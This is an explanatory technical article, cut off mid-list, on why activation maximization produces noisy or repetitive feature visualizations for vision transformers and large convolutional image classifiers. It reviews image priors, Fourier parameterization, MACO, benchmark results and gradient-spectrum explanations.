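# Why activation maximization fails on vision transformers and large image models

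## What is activation maximization, and what does it rely on?

Activation maximization is a method for finding out what a part of a neural network detects. It starts from an image of random noise and changes the pixels in small steps to make the chosen part, called the target unit, respond more strongly. The resulting image, called a feature visualization, should show the kind of pattern that activates the unit, such as an edge at some angle, fur, or the shiny green skin of a bell pepper. Researchers got readable images with this method from the image classifiers of the 2010s, which were convolutional networks. The same method often produces noise or repeated fragments when applied to large modern convolutional networks or to vision transformers (ViTs), a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of square patches. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of which involve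 an assumption about the network that the method depends on.

The method has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents activation maximization as the same kind of search, carried out on artificial neurons. Another way to search is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those with the strongest response. But if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph doesn't show which of the two matters, and the collection may not contain the most informative image. An image built from scratch can settle such questions. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015)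 generated pictures of dumbbells from a classifier, and the dumbbells came with a muscular arm attached, which suggests that the network had never learned to tell the two apart.

### The objective

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name. They held the trained weights fixed and looked for the input x, among all inputs of a given length ‖x‖ = ρ, that makes a unit's activation as high as possible. For a unit in the first layer the answer is simple: its activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the best input is the weight pattern itself, rescaled to length ρ. Deeper units have no such formula. There they used gradient ascent, which computes how the activation L would change with each pixel and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it:

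x ← x + η ∂L/∂x

Here η is the step size. Backpropagation computes the gradient, as it does in training, but the update changes the image and leaves the weights fixed. Erhan and colleagues began with random pixels and rescaled the image after every step to the average length of the training examples. Their networks had three hidden layers and took in handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or photographic patches of 12 × 12. To their surprise, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. The update has hardly changed since. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the same formula but doesn't fix the image's length.

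Later work mostly replaced the fixed length with a penalty. In the notation of Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, the goal is

x* = argmax { L(x) − λ R(x) }

where L(x) is the response of the target unit, R(x) grows as the image looks less natural, and λ sets the exchange rate between them.

L depends on the target. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. One filter's responses at all positions form a map called a channel, and each entry in that map is a neuron. For a neuron, L is the value of that entry. For a channel, L is the sum or average of the whole map, so the pattern may appear anywhere in the image. For a class such as "bell pepper", L is the logit, the classifier's raw score for that class. All three can be written as an inner product between a layer's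 activations and a chosen vector, as in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015). A vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere selects one unit, while a vector with several nonzero entries defines a direction that mixes units.

The choice of the logit over the probability goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who first applied the method to ImageNet classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. A classifier turns its logits S into probabilities with the softmax function, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k), so an optimizer can raise P_c by lowering the other classes' logits, without adding anything that resembles class c. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximizing the probability and got poor pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got poor pictures this way too but were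 less sure why; the softmax may just be hard to optimize through.

### Why ascent alone gives noise

Without a penalty or other constraint, the procedure fails even on the old networks. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image and maximized the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a variant of the eight-layer convolutional network AlexNet. CaffeNet classified the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees only high-frequency noise, meaning detail that changes from one pixel to the next.

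Near any image x, the response is roughly linear in the pixels, so adding a small change δ raises it by about g·δ, where g is the gradient. If every pixel value moves by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the response, the total gain is about ε Σ|gᵢ|. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changes too small to notice individually can add up to a very large response. L does not require neighbouring pixels to change together, as they do when a real object enters a picture. The network was also never trained to respond to such inputs in any particular way. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe convolutional networks as essentially "unspecified" outside the domain of natural images.

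When the same search starts from a photograph, it produces an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but that the network puts in another class. In a well-known case, a network classified an altered photograph of a school bus as an ostrich. According to Olah and colleagues, carefully tuning the step size does not remove the noise. If the optimization runs long enough, some of what the unit detects appears, but high-frequency patterns dominate the image. They suspected that part of the noise comes from the gradient, because of the way convolutional networks skip pixels.

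### The standard recipe

To get a readable picture, researchers add an image prior, which is a constraint or penalty that steers the search toward images that resemble natural ones. Three kinds of prior became standard.

The oldest is a penalty on the image itself. Simonyan and colleagues penalized only its squared length. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, introduced a penalty on roughness, total variation, for the related task of reconstructing a photograph from a network's activations:

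R(x) = Σ { (x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))² }^(β/2)

The sum runs over all pixels, and each term measures how much a pixel differs from its neighbours to the right and below. Noise makes nearly every term large, while flat patches add nothing to the sum. With the exponent β set to 1, Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions contained isolated spikes. Raising it to 2 removed the spikes but washed out the edges. Every penalty of this family weakens edges, because real edges are high-frequency detail too. Blurring the image slightly at each step has much the same effect. Mahendran and Vedaldi also bounded pixel intensity, because in a network without normalization layers, an optimizer can raise the activations just by stretching the range of the pixel values.

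The second kind changes the variables of the search. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine stripes, and the Fourier transform F converts pixels into the strengths and positions of those waves. Fourier parameterization optimizes the wave components z and recovers the image as x = F⁻¹(z · w), where the fixed weights w boost the low frequencies so that broad structure develops faster than fine detail. Olah and colleagues also measured how the colour channels correlate in the training images and optimized in coordinates without that correlation. Unlike total variation, changing the variables adds no term to the objective. It changes the path of the search, but every image, including noise, remains possible.

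Random transformations are the third kind. Before each step the program shifts, scales or rotates the image at random, and the search then maximizes the average response over all these versions:

x* = argmax E_τ { L(τ(x)) }

where τ is a randomly drawn transformation. In practice each step uses one fresh draw, or a few, in place of the full average. Shifting by a few pixels, or jitter, came from Mordvintsev and colleagues in 2015. Mahendran and Vedaldi put it in the form above and found that it gave larger and crisper structures for AlexNet's "tree frog" output. The reasoning is that a pattern which excites the unit only at one exact alignment loses its effect under the shifts, while a recognizable frog keeps it. Later variants crop the image at random or add noise to it.

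What became the reference recipe combines the second and third kinds. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used it in 2017 on GoogLeNet, a 22-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For most of their images they ran 2,560 steps of the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.05, in Fourier space with decorrelated colours. At every step they

1. padded the image by 16 pixels,
2. shifted it by up to 16 pixels,
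3. scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05,
4. rotated it by up to 5 degrees,
5. shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, and
6. cropped the padding away.

The list has no total-variation term, but other groups have used different combinations. For example, in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) worked in pixel space with total variation, jitter, random colour changes and added Gaussian noise.

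Researchers chose these settings by judging the pictures, not by deriving them from a theory of what networks compute. According to an essay on the website of Explainable Intelligent Systems, they kept a change to the procedure if it made the pictures easier for people to understand, and dropped it otherwise. On this view, the pictures show the most intelligible side of what a unit does, and their clarity is no evidence that the network itself is intelligible. The criticism seems fair, and it also applies to newer models. Researchers tuned the numbers above on particular convolutional networks, so the same numbers may not suit another design.

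### Learned generators

A fourth kind of prior is far stronger. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, trained a second network, a generator G, to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. They then optimized the code h instead of the pixels:

h* = argmax { L(G(h)) − λ‖h‖ }

The search is now limited to images that G can produce, and the results look close to photographs, but this makes them harder to interpret. When a unit's picture contains a well-formed candle with a glow around it, the candle may reflect what the unit detects, or the generator may have added it because that is how it renders candles. Fel and colleagues consider the two contributions impossible to separate. They also leave learned generators out of their benchmark to keep the comparison fair, because a generator forces every picture to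 resemble natural images and would inevitably do better on scores that measure this resemblance.

Nguyen and his co-authors disagreed in part. They argued that the overall structure of the objects comes from the target network, and their generator, trained only on ImageNet, produced good pictures of scenes for a network trained on a different dataset. But their other results suggest that the generator contributes a large share. They had trained it to reconstruct images from the activations of CaffeNet. For the same target network, generators that worked from CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced highly repeated fragments, while one that worked from a later layer produced coherent objects. Quality was best when CaffeNet was also the target, lower for GoogLeNet, and lower still for the 50-layer ResNet, although they acknowledged that the cause might instead be that depth weakens the gradient.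 They also chose their settings by picking the best-looking results, and found no correlation between how strongly a neuron responded and how recognizable its picture was.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The important design feature of a convolutional network here is stride, the number of pixels between one position of a filter and the next. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time. Pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, increase the spacing further. By AlexNet's last pooling layer, neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart in the image. VGG-16, a deeper network from the same period, starts with a stride of 1 and also reaches a spacing of 32 pixels, by doubling it five times.

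A ViT reduces the image to a coarse grid of patches in its first layer. The common model ViT-B/16 divides a 224 × 224 image into a fixed 14 × 14 grid of square patches, each 16 pixels wide. Its patch embedding multiplies the 768 pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to produce a vector of 768 numbers, called the patch token. This is equivalent to a convolution with filters 16 pixels wide and a stride of 16, so the patches don't overlap. The model then adds a position embedding to each token, which is a learned vector specific to the patch's place on the grid. Without it, the later layers would have no information about where a patch came from.

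Twelve blocks then process the tokens, and each block has two main parts. The first is attention, which moves information between patches. The model computes a query, a key and a value vector from every token. It takes the dot product of token i's query with token j's key, scales it, and applies a softmax over all j to get a weight aᵢⱼ. The output for token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ. Any patch can therefore influence any other from the first block on, whereas a neuron early in a convolutional network depends on a small window of pixels.

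The second part, the feed-forward layer, processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768. Activation maximization often targets units in the expanded layer. For such a unit, Ghiasi and colleagues define L as the sum of its activations over all patches, which makes the unit the counterpart of a channel.

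Attention and feed-forward layers add their outputs to the token and do not replace it, so a token's vector can grow long on its way through the network. Layer normalization keeps this from upsetting the next computation. Before each of the two parts, the model takes the token's 768 numbers, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry:

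LN(v) = γ · (v − mean(v)) / std(v) + β

(This β is a learned offset, not the exponent in total variation.) Doubling every number in v leaves LN(v) practically unchanged, so the next computation depends on a token's direction but not its length.

There is also a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. It passes through the same blocks as the patch tokens, and the classifier computes the logits from its final state. It may matter less than this role suggests. When Ghiasi and colleagues kept it apart from the patch tokens until the last of the twelve blocks, the model still classified 78.6% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 84.2% normally. Most of the processing before the last block evidently takes place in the patch tokens.

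### What the recipe assumes

Put together, the objective and its priors give good pictures only if several things hold for the model:

- The gradient with respect to the pixels contains enough broad, smooth structure for the optimizer to build on, once the recipe has damped the fine detail.
- A small shift, rotation or change of scale leaves the response to a real feature nearly the same and weakens the response to noise. Jitter helps only where both are true.
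- The patterns that drive the unit are ones that people can recognize. An accurate picture of a pattern invisible to people would look like a failure.
- The unit stands for one feature, or for a few related ones. Even GoogLeNet broke this rule at times: Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars.
- The response depends on image content across the patches or positions, and no handful of them dominates the computation for reasons unrelated to what the image shows.
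- More activation means a better example. Erhan and colleagues reasoned that the input with the maximal response "could be a good first-order representation" of what a unit does. This requires the unit to behave, at values that no photograph ever produces, as it does at ordinary ones.

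## What goes wrong, and in which models?

On newer networks, activation maximization goes wrong in three main ways: the picture fills with fine-grained noise, it repeats one motif, or the network doesn't assign the finished picture to the target class, whose logit the optimizer was raising. These problems often occur together, but some pictures look meaningless to a person and the network still assigns them to the target class.

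### The kinds of failure

Activation maximization on a ViT can produce noisy images, even with the standard recipe, which was meant to prevent noise. When Fel and colleagues maximized a ViT's logits using Fourier parameterization, the resulting images had much more high-frequency content than photographs do. They did not see this in VGG or in LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. Within a ViT, the amount of noise depends heavily on the target. Ghiasi and colleagues got readable pictures from units in the feed-forward layers, but when they targeted the key, query and value vectors, high-frequency patterns dominated and the pictures no longer differed between early and deep layers.

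*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compared several methods for generating pictures from five ImageNet classifiers. Fourier parameterization and MACO both covered the picture with copies of the same fragments on the convolutional ResNet50 and on ViT-L-32, a large ViT with 32-pixel patches. MACO, which Fel and colleagues introduced, fixes the strength of every wave at its average in natural photographs, so the optimizer can change only the waves' positions.

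The objective may explain part of this. ResNet50 averages its last feature map over all positions before it computes the logits, so each further copy of a useful fragment can raise the logit a little more. But the fragments also repeat in ViTs that compute their logits from the class token, without this averaging. The repeated patterns also seem to erase the differences between classes. Görgün and colleagues plotted the activations that images of five dog breeds produced in the layer before the logits. Photographs formed five separate clusters, while the pictures from the Fourier-based methods all landed on a single point far from those clusters. The plot is only suggestive, because reducing many dimensions to two can distort distances.

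An optimized picture can be misclassified because the objective raises only the target class's logit and ignores the others, while a classifier picks the class with the highest logit. A pattern that raises "Maltese dog" may raise another class even more. In one example from ResNet50, the MACO picture for "Maltese dog" was classified as a silky terrier with probability 0.41 and a coral reef with probability 0.20. Confusing two small long-haired dogs is a small error, but the coral reef suggests that the picture contains patterns unrelated to its class. Cropping may add to the problem. During optimization the network receives enlarged crops that cover about a quarter of the picture on average, so if it then has to classify the whole picture, every motif appears smaller than it did during optimization.

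Something similar happens with units inside the network. Görgün and colleagues generated pictures for 90 inner neurons of ResNet50 and compared each neuron's response with its response to the 50 photographs that activate it most. On average, the Fourier and MACO pictures activated the neuron less than those photographs. A Fourier picture activated it more than a photograph in only about 31% of comparisons, and a MACO picture in about 26%. The comparison is demanding because the photographs are the strongest activators in the whole training set, but a method that searches for the strongest response should do well on it.

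### Distance from real photographs

Fel and colleagues built the first systematic benchmark for these methods. They generated 500 pictures, each optimized to maximize the logit of one ImageNet class, on three models: a standard ViT, FlexiViT (a ViT trained to work with several patch sizes) and ResNetV2 (a revised ResNet). They compared MACO with two older methods, Fourier parameterization and optimization in pixel space, both of which used a set of ten random transformations.

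Their plausibility score is the distance from a picture to the nearest photograph of the same class, measured in the network's intermediate layers, so a lower score is better. Fourier pictures scored 1815 on FlexiViT, 1817 on the ViT and 1837 on ResNetV2. MACO pictures scored 1473, 1097 and 1248 on the same networks. These scores are useful for comparing methods on one network, but less useful for judging which network gives the worst pictures, because distances inside two different networks don't share a scale.

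The second score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares whole collections of images. Another network, Inception v3, turns every image into a vector of features. The features of the generated pictures have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and those of the photographs have mean μ₂ and covariance Σ₂. The distance is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the average picture differs from the average photograph, and the second when the pictures vary in a different way. Two identical collections would score 0. Fourier pictures scored 250 on FlexiViT, 258 on the ViT and 318 on ResNetV2, and MACO improved these only to 231, 242 and 313.

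The FID scores are easier to compare across models because they all use features from Inception v3. The convolutional network has the worst score with all three methods. But the benchmark includes no older network such as VGG, so it can't show how much worse the newer ones are. Fel and colleagues also caution that a realistic picture isn't necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on something unnatural, an accurate picture of it would get a poor score.

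### Do the pictures help people?

To find out, Fel and colleagues ran an online study. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and predicted which copy would activate the network's class unit more. One group could consult Fourier pictures for the class, a second had whole MACO pictures, a third had MACO pictures with the less important areas masked out, and a control group had no pictures. Each participant judged 57 pairs, covering 19 classes on each of VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. The analysis included 174 people and excluded another 17 who had scored significantly below chance.

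Both MACO groups did significantly better than the control group, which saw no pictures. Their odds of a correct answer were about twice as high with the masked pictures and 2.5 times as high with the whole ones. The Fourier group did not differ significantly from the control group, but Fourier pictures may still help. The reported differences between groups imply that they raised the odds of a correct answer by about 30%, an effect too small for this study to separate from chance.

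Participants found the ViT significantly harder to predict than either convolutional network. But this difference is an average over all four groups, including the one that saw no pictures, so the questions about the ViT may have been harder. A statistical model that let the effect of the pictures vary by network also fitted no better. Participants did no better on VGG16 than on the newer ResNet50, and possibly a little worse, so the study doesn't support the idea that older networks are easier to understand.

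### Do classifiers recognize the pictures?

Görgün and colleagues tested more architectures, using publicly available networks trained on ImageNet. They generated pictures for every class from three random starts and checked how often the network that produced a picture assigned it to the target class. Then they had CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, label the same pictures by choosing among the ImageNet class names. CLIP played no part in the optimization, so its score is a rough substitute for asking an outside viewer. For comparison, they also gave CLIP real ImageNet photographs that the original network had classified correctly.

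| Network | Fourier, own network | MACO, own network | Fourier, CLIP | MACO, CLIP | Photographs, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3% | 29.4% | 6.7% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 60.1% | 66.1% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3% | 44.3% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0% | 24.9% | 10.3% | 17.5% | 65.8% |

ConvNeXt (2022) and DenseNet121 (2017) are convolutional networks. For all five networks, CLIP recognizes far fewer optimized pictures than photographs. Its scores are still well above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, so the pictures contain some information about their class.

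The convolutional networks fail about as badly as the ViTs, so an explanation based only on what ViTs lack, such as convolution, can't fully account for the failures. By CLIP score, ViT-L-32 gives the most legible pictures and ViT-L-16 the least, with the three convolutional networks in between, and the order is the same for Fourier parameterization and MACO. Size doesn't predict this order, since DenseNet121 has only about 8 million parameters but ranks between the two ViTs, which are nearly the same size at about 300 million. The ViTs differ mainly in patch width, which suggests that the patches matter in some way.

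The good result for ViT-L-32 could be an artifact of the test. The version of CLIP that Görgün and colleagues used also divides images into 32-pixel patches, so it might be less sensitive to flaws that follow the same grid. But they also computed FID with features from ResNet50, which has no patches, and ViT-L-32 again did better than the three convolutional networks. Its Fourier pictures scored 332, compared with 410 to 454 for theirs.

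The table also shows that a model can classify a picture correctly even when an outside viewer, CLIP, can't identify it. ConvNeXt assigns 60% of its Fourier pictures to the right class, the highest share of the five models, but CLIP recognizes fewer than 3% of them. With Plug-In Inversion, another method in the comparison, ConvNeXt classifies every picture correctly, while CLIP classifies only about 2% correctly. For ResNet50, most Fourier pictures are both misclassified and illegible to CLIP.

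These baselines may be somewhat too low. Görgün and colleagues ran Fourier parameterization with only MACO's added noise and random crops, leaving out the rotations and other transformations of the standard recipe. The scores also don't always match human judgement. When they raised the resolution of the MACO pictures from 224 to 1,024 pixels per side, they found them easier to read, but on ResNet50 the CLIP score fell from 12.9% to 1.6%. This is a good reason not to put much weight on a difference of a few percentage points.

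Their comparison also leaves out VGG and GoogLeNet. Older networks probably do better, but the evidence is mainly the readable pictures that researchers published from them and the lower noise that Fel and colleagues observed in VGG and LeNet. None of these studies compared old and new networks using the same settings and scores.

### A more favourable report

In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi report usable pictures from three convolutional networks (MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They ran 1,000 optimization steps with Fourier parameterization and random transformations. All four networks produced red and black spots for the ladybug logit. The monarch butterfly logit produced orange and black wings, and the pineapple logit produced clusters of yellow-green shapes.

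These results conflict less with the others than they seem to. Their ViT has 86 million parameters, under a third as many as the large ViTs in the table, and they acknowledge that optimization gets harder as models grow, especially for large ViTs. They also describe their ViT pictures as diffuse and without clear boundaries. They found repeated clusters of ladybugs and butterflies in MobileNet, which has 4.2 million parameters, so repetition isn't limited to large networks.

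Zhu and Cangelosi show visualizations of channels from early to late layers of the convolutional networks, but only from layers 1 to 5 of 12 in the ViT. The ViT images progress from dots and stripes to more complex arrangements. A ViT channel here is one entry of the token vector, combined over all tokens, rather than a unit in the feed-forward layer. They do not test the later ViT layers or the attention vectors, in which Ghiasi and colleagues had found noise.

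The main weakness is that Zhu and Cangelosi didn't measure how readable the pictures are. They judged them by eye, knowing the target class. Görgün and colleagues note, about one part of their own user study, that a class name reveals what the picture should show. Ladybugs, monarchs and pineapples also have distinctive colours and textures, so a few correct patches are enough to suggest them. A method with a low success rate can also still produce good examples. CLIP recognized only about a tenth of the Fourier pictures from ViT-L-32, but that is roughly a hundred of the thousand ImageNet classes. The pictures show that the method can recover some class-specific colour and texture from a ViT, but not that it does so reliably.

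### Encoders trained without ImageNet labels

All these networks are ImageNet classifiers, but many current vision systems rely on encoders trained on unlabelled images, video or captions. Researchers studying such encoders can avoid the problem by showing real images. For example, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) illustrates features of DINOv2 and CLIP with the patches and photographs that activate them most. Two papers from 2026 optimized images for encoders of this kind, with different results.

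Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied MACO to a convolutional version of DINOv3, an encoder trained on unlabelled images. They targeted features from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a small number of features from a large dictionary). They adjusted each method so that its pictures activated a feature about as strongly as its top four ImageNet photographs did. Even at this level, the MACO pictures often contained high-frequency artifacts.

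They then chose 100 features at random and showed raters four pictures per feature without saying which method had made them. The raters described what the pictures had in common and scored how clear it was, from 1 to 4. Four human raters gave MACO an average of 1.92. Pictures from the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, which uses an image-generating diffusion model, averaged 2.92. Clearer pictures of these features were therefore possible, although the diffusion model may have supplied some of the clarity. The study had few raters and no photographs for comparison, but it shows that the problem extends to a convolutional network trained without labels, and to targets other than logits and single neurons.

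Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, had more success with V-JEPA 2, a 40-layer ViT trained on video. They maximized the output of a second model, TRIBE v2, rather than V-JEPA 2's own units. TRIBE v2 uses V-JEPA 2's activations to predict responses at about 20,000 points on the human cortex, and the target was the average prediction for one brain region minus the average for the rest. For V1, which responds to edges, they got dense fields of small edges. For a region that responds to faces, all five random starts produced eyes, noses or mouths. For one that responds to scenes, they got only straight lines, which they decline to call scenes.

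The settings helped a great deal. Bladon and Bent optimized grey images on a 64 × 64 Fourier grid and enlarged them to 256 × 256, so the images could contain almost no detail finer than 8 pixels. When they allowed colour, a high-frequency texture appeared over the face, but the predicted response barely changed, from 0.339 to 0.343. The predicted response to a photograph of a face was only 0.080. They also judged the pictures themselves, knowing what each region should prefer, and replaced one of the five face pictures in their main figure with the clearest face they had ever obtained. Still, recognizable structure emerged from a very large ViT without a learned generator. The target may partly explain this, since a prediction averaged over a whole brain region is a much broader signal than one neuron or one logit.

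## Why do the images fill with fine-grained noise?

Bladon and Bent got recognizable faces from a 40-layer ViT by optimizing images that could hold almost no fine detail. This result fits the explanation Fel and colleagues proposed in 2023 that, in large models, fine detail builds up during optimization despite the parts of the method meant to limit it.

### The spectrum of the pictures

Fel and colleagues used Fourier parameterization to generate ten pictures for each of a ViT's 1,000 ImageNet logits. They took the Fourier transform of each picture, which gives the strength of each wave in it, and averaged these strengths over all the pictures. They did the same for the photographs in ImageNet's training set. Broad waves hold most of the energy in photographs. The ViT's pictures had far more energy in the fine waves than the photographs did, unlike the pictures generated from LeNet and VGG.

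Fel and colleagues suggest that the low-frequency boost, the weights that make broad structure develop first, may stop working when a model is too deep. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the suggestion just as tentatively. Fel and colleagues also call it common knowledge that deeper models need more and larger random transformations, and report that for modern architectures no number of transformations is enough.

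Depth is a plausible cause, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because a ViT also differs from VGG in its patches, attention and normalization. The two large ViTs that Görgün and colleagues tested are equally deep, but CLIP recognized far more of the Fourier pictures from the one with larger patches. A cleaner test would measure the same spectrum for shallow and deep versions of one architecture.

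### What the low-frequency boost does

Let f be the number of complete waves that fit across the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, f = 1 is a single broad gradation, and f = 100 is a pattern that repeats about every two pixels. A complex number X_f describes the strength and position of the wave in the image. The optimizer changes a variable z_f, which determines X_f through X_f = w_f z_f, where w_f is a weight. A natural choice is w_f = 1/f, because the strength of the waves in photographs falls off at about that rate.

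Write G_f for the gradient of the response with respect to X_f. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z_f is w_f G_f. A plain gradient step with step size η therefore changes z_f by η w_f G_f, and the image changes by

ΔX_f = w_f · (η w_f G_f) = η w_f² G_f

The weight is applied twice, once to the gradient and once when the waves are converted back into an image. If the gradients are equally strong before weighting, the wave at f = 1 therefore changes 10,000 times as much as the wave at f = 100.

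The standard recipe uses Adam, which divides the step for each variable by a running average of the size of that variable's gradient. Since w_f scales the gradient by the same factor at every step, the division cancels it. While the gradient keeps a steady direction, the change is approximately

ΔX_f ≈ η w_f · G_f / |G_f|

The weight is now applied only once, so the broad wave's advantage shrinks to 100 to 1. The strength of the gradient no longer matters either, so a fine wave with a weak but steady gradient grows as fast as one with a strong gradient.

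Without weights, plain gradient steps in Fourier space are the same as plain gradient steps on the pixels, apart from a constant that the step size absorbs. The Fourier transform only describes the same image in other coordinates. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* says the Fourier form inherently suppresses high-frequency artifacts, but its update rule has no w. Its readable pictures must be smooth because of the random transformations or some detail of the code that the formula leaves out.

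Even a 100-to-1 handicap only slows the growth of the fine waves. According to *Feature Visualization*, they can still form if the gradient keeps pushing for them. In a run of 2,560 Adam steps, a steadily pushed wave at f = 100 moves as far as a wave at f = 1 does in about 26 steps. With plain gradient steps and equal gradients, it would move only about a quarter as far as the f = 1 wave does in one step. The broad waves may also reach a point where further growth no longer raises the response, while the fine ones continue to grow.

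Fine waves are also far more numerous. An image has two dimensions, so the number of waves with frequency near f grows in proportion to f, and there are about a hundred times as many near f = 100 as near f = 1. Under Adam each contributes about w_f |G_f| to the rise in the response, so together the waves near f contribute in proportion to

f × (1/f) × |G_f| = |G_f|

If the gradient is equally strong at every frequency, at least half of the gain in each step comes from patterns that repeat within four pixels. The boost makes each of these fine patterns weak, but they are still important as a group.

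Unlike the boost, a penalty can limit how large a wave grows because it increases with the wave's size. With the exponent β = 2, the total variation penalty on a wave is roughly λf²|X_f|², so growth stops where the gradient balances the penalty's gradient, at about |X_f| = |G_f| / (2λf²).

For Fel and colleagues' suggestion to explain the noise under Adam, the high-frequency gradients in deep models would have to be steadier, pointing the same way from one step to the next despite the random transformations. Stronger gradients alone would hardly matter. Recording G_f during the optimization of a VGG and a ViT could test this, since the published spectra describe only the finished pictures. Another test is to replace 1/f with 1/f², keep everything else fixed, and see whether the ViT pictures clear up. If they do, the 1/f boost to low frequencies was too weak for the number of steps.

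### Where noisy gradients may come from

The optimizer can only build up fine detail that is present in the gradient. Olah and colleagues suspected that this detail comes from the operations that shrink the image as it passes through a convolutional network, but said they didn't fully understand the noise.

Backpropagation runs each operation in reverse, so an operation that shrinks the image on the forward pass enlarges the gradient on the way back. The reverse of a convolution is called a deconvolution, or transposed convolution. Image generators use the same operation to enlarge their output, and *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) warns that at worst it produces artifacts by default. One reason is that the filter positions overlap unevenly. When a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row, two filter positions cover every second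 pixel and one position covers each pixel in between. In two dimensions, the coverage varies between one, two and four positions, so the gradient can contain a checkerboard unrelated to the image.

Max pooling has a harsher effect. It keeps only the largest of, say, four neighbouring values, so in the backward pass that position gets the whole gradient and the other three get zero. Average pooling divides the gradient equally among all four, which is much smoother.

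Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured these effects in *Saliency Strikes Back*, a study of attribution maps, which use the gradient to mark the parts of a photograph that influenced a classification. For each layer of a ResNet50, they computed the gradient's strength at every frequency and fitted a straight line to the result. A steep downward slope means the gradient has little fine detail, and a slope near zero means it has a lot.

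The slope jumped towards zero at each downsampling step between the network's blocks and stayed about level within them. An untrained ResNet50 followed nearly the same curve, so the noise comes from the architecture, not from training. When Muzellec and colleagues switched to average pooling, the fine detail fell sharply, though some remained. VGG16 behaved similarly. Reducing the stride of its pooling layers from 2 to 1 also reduced the noise, but increasing it to 4 made little difference.

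They then asked whether the fine detail carries information. A gradient predicts how much the output will change when the image changes slightly. After they filtered out the high frequencies, the prediction was almost as accurate as before, so they concluded that this part of the gradient is mostly noise. That conclusion applies better to attribution maps than to activation maximization, because an optimizer moves along the gradient instead of trying typical small changes to a photograph. To first order, a plain step along the high-frequency part raises the response in proportion to that part's squared size, so detail that is useless for explaining a photograph can still steer the search.

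However, noise from pooling does not explain well why newer models fail. VGG16 has noisy gradients, but Fel and colleagues saw no excess of fine detail in pictures from VGG. GoogLeNet has both strided convolutions and max pooling, yet the standard recipe worked best on it. ViTs have no max pooling, yet their pictures had the excess. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering the gradient helped ViTs less than it helped convolutional networks. They attribute this to smoother gradients and the absence of pooling and striding, and suggest that a different phenomenon may be at work in transformers.

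A ViT has one large stride, in its patch embedding, which Muzellec and colleagues don't discuss. The patches don't overlap, so uneven coverage can't arise. But if the learned matrix E turns a patch into a token, and g is the gradient at that token, the gradient at the patch's pixels is Eᵀg. This gradient is a mixture of the patterns stored in E and is as fine-grained as they are. Nothing forces adjacent patches to match at their border.

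The mismatch isn't decisive, because Muzellec and colleagues measured gradients at photographs, and activation maximization soon produces images unlike photographs. A direct test would be to train the same network once with max pooling and once with average pooling, then run the same activation maximization procedure on both. If the noise comes from downsampling, the network with average pooling should give visibly cleaner images.

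### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues designed MACO to remove the excess whatever its origin. They write each wave as z = r e^(iφ), where the magnitude r is its strength and the phase φ is its position. Experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly from the phase, so MACO optimizes φ and leaves r alone. It works as follows:

1. Average the magnitude of each wave over the photographs in ImageNet. This gives r and has to be done only once.
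2. Build an image x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)) from r and the current phases.
3. Add random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to every pixel, cut out a random crop, and enlarge it.
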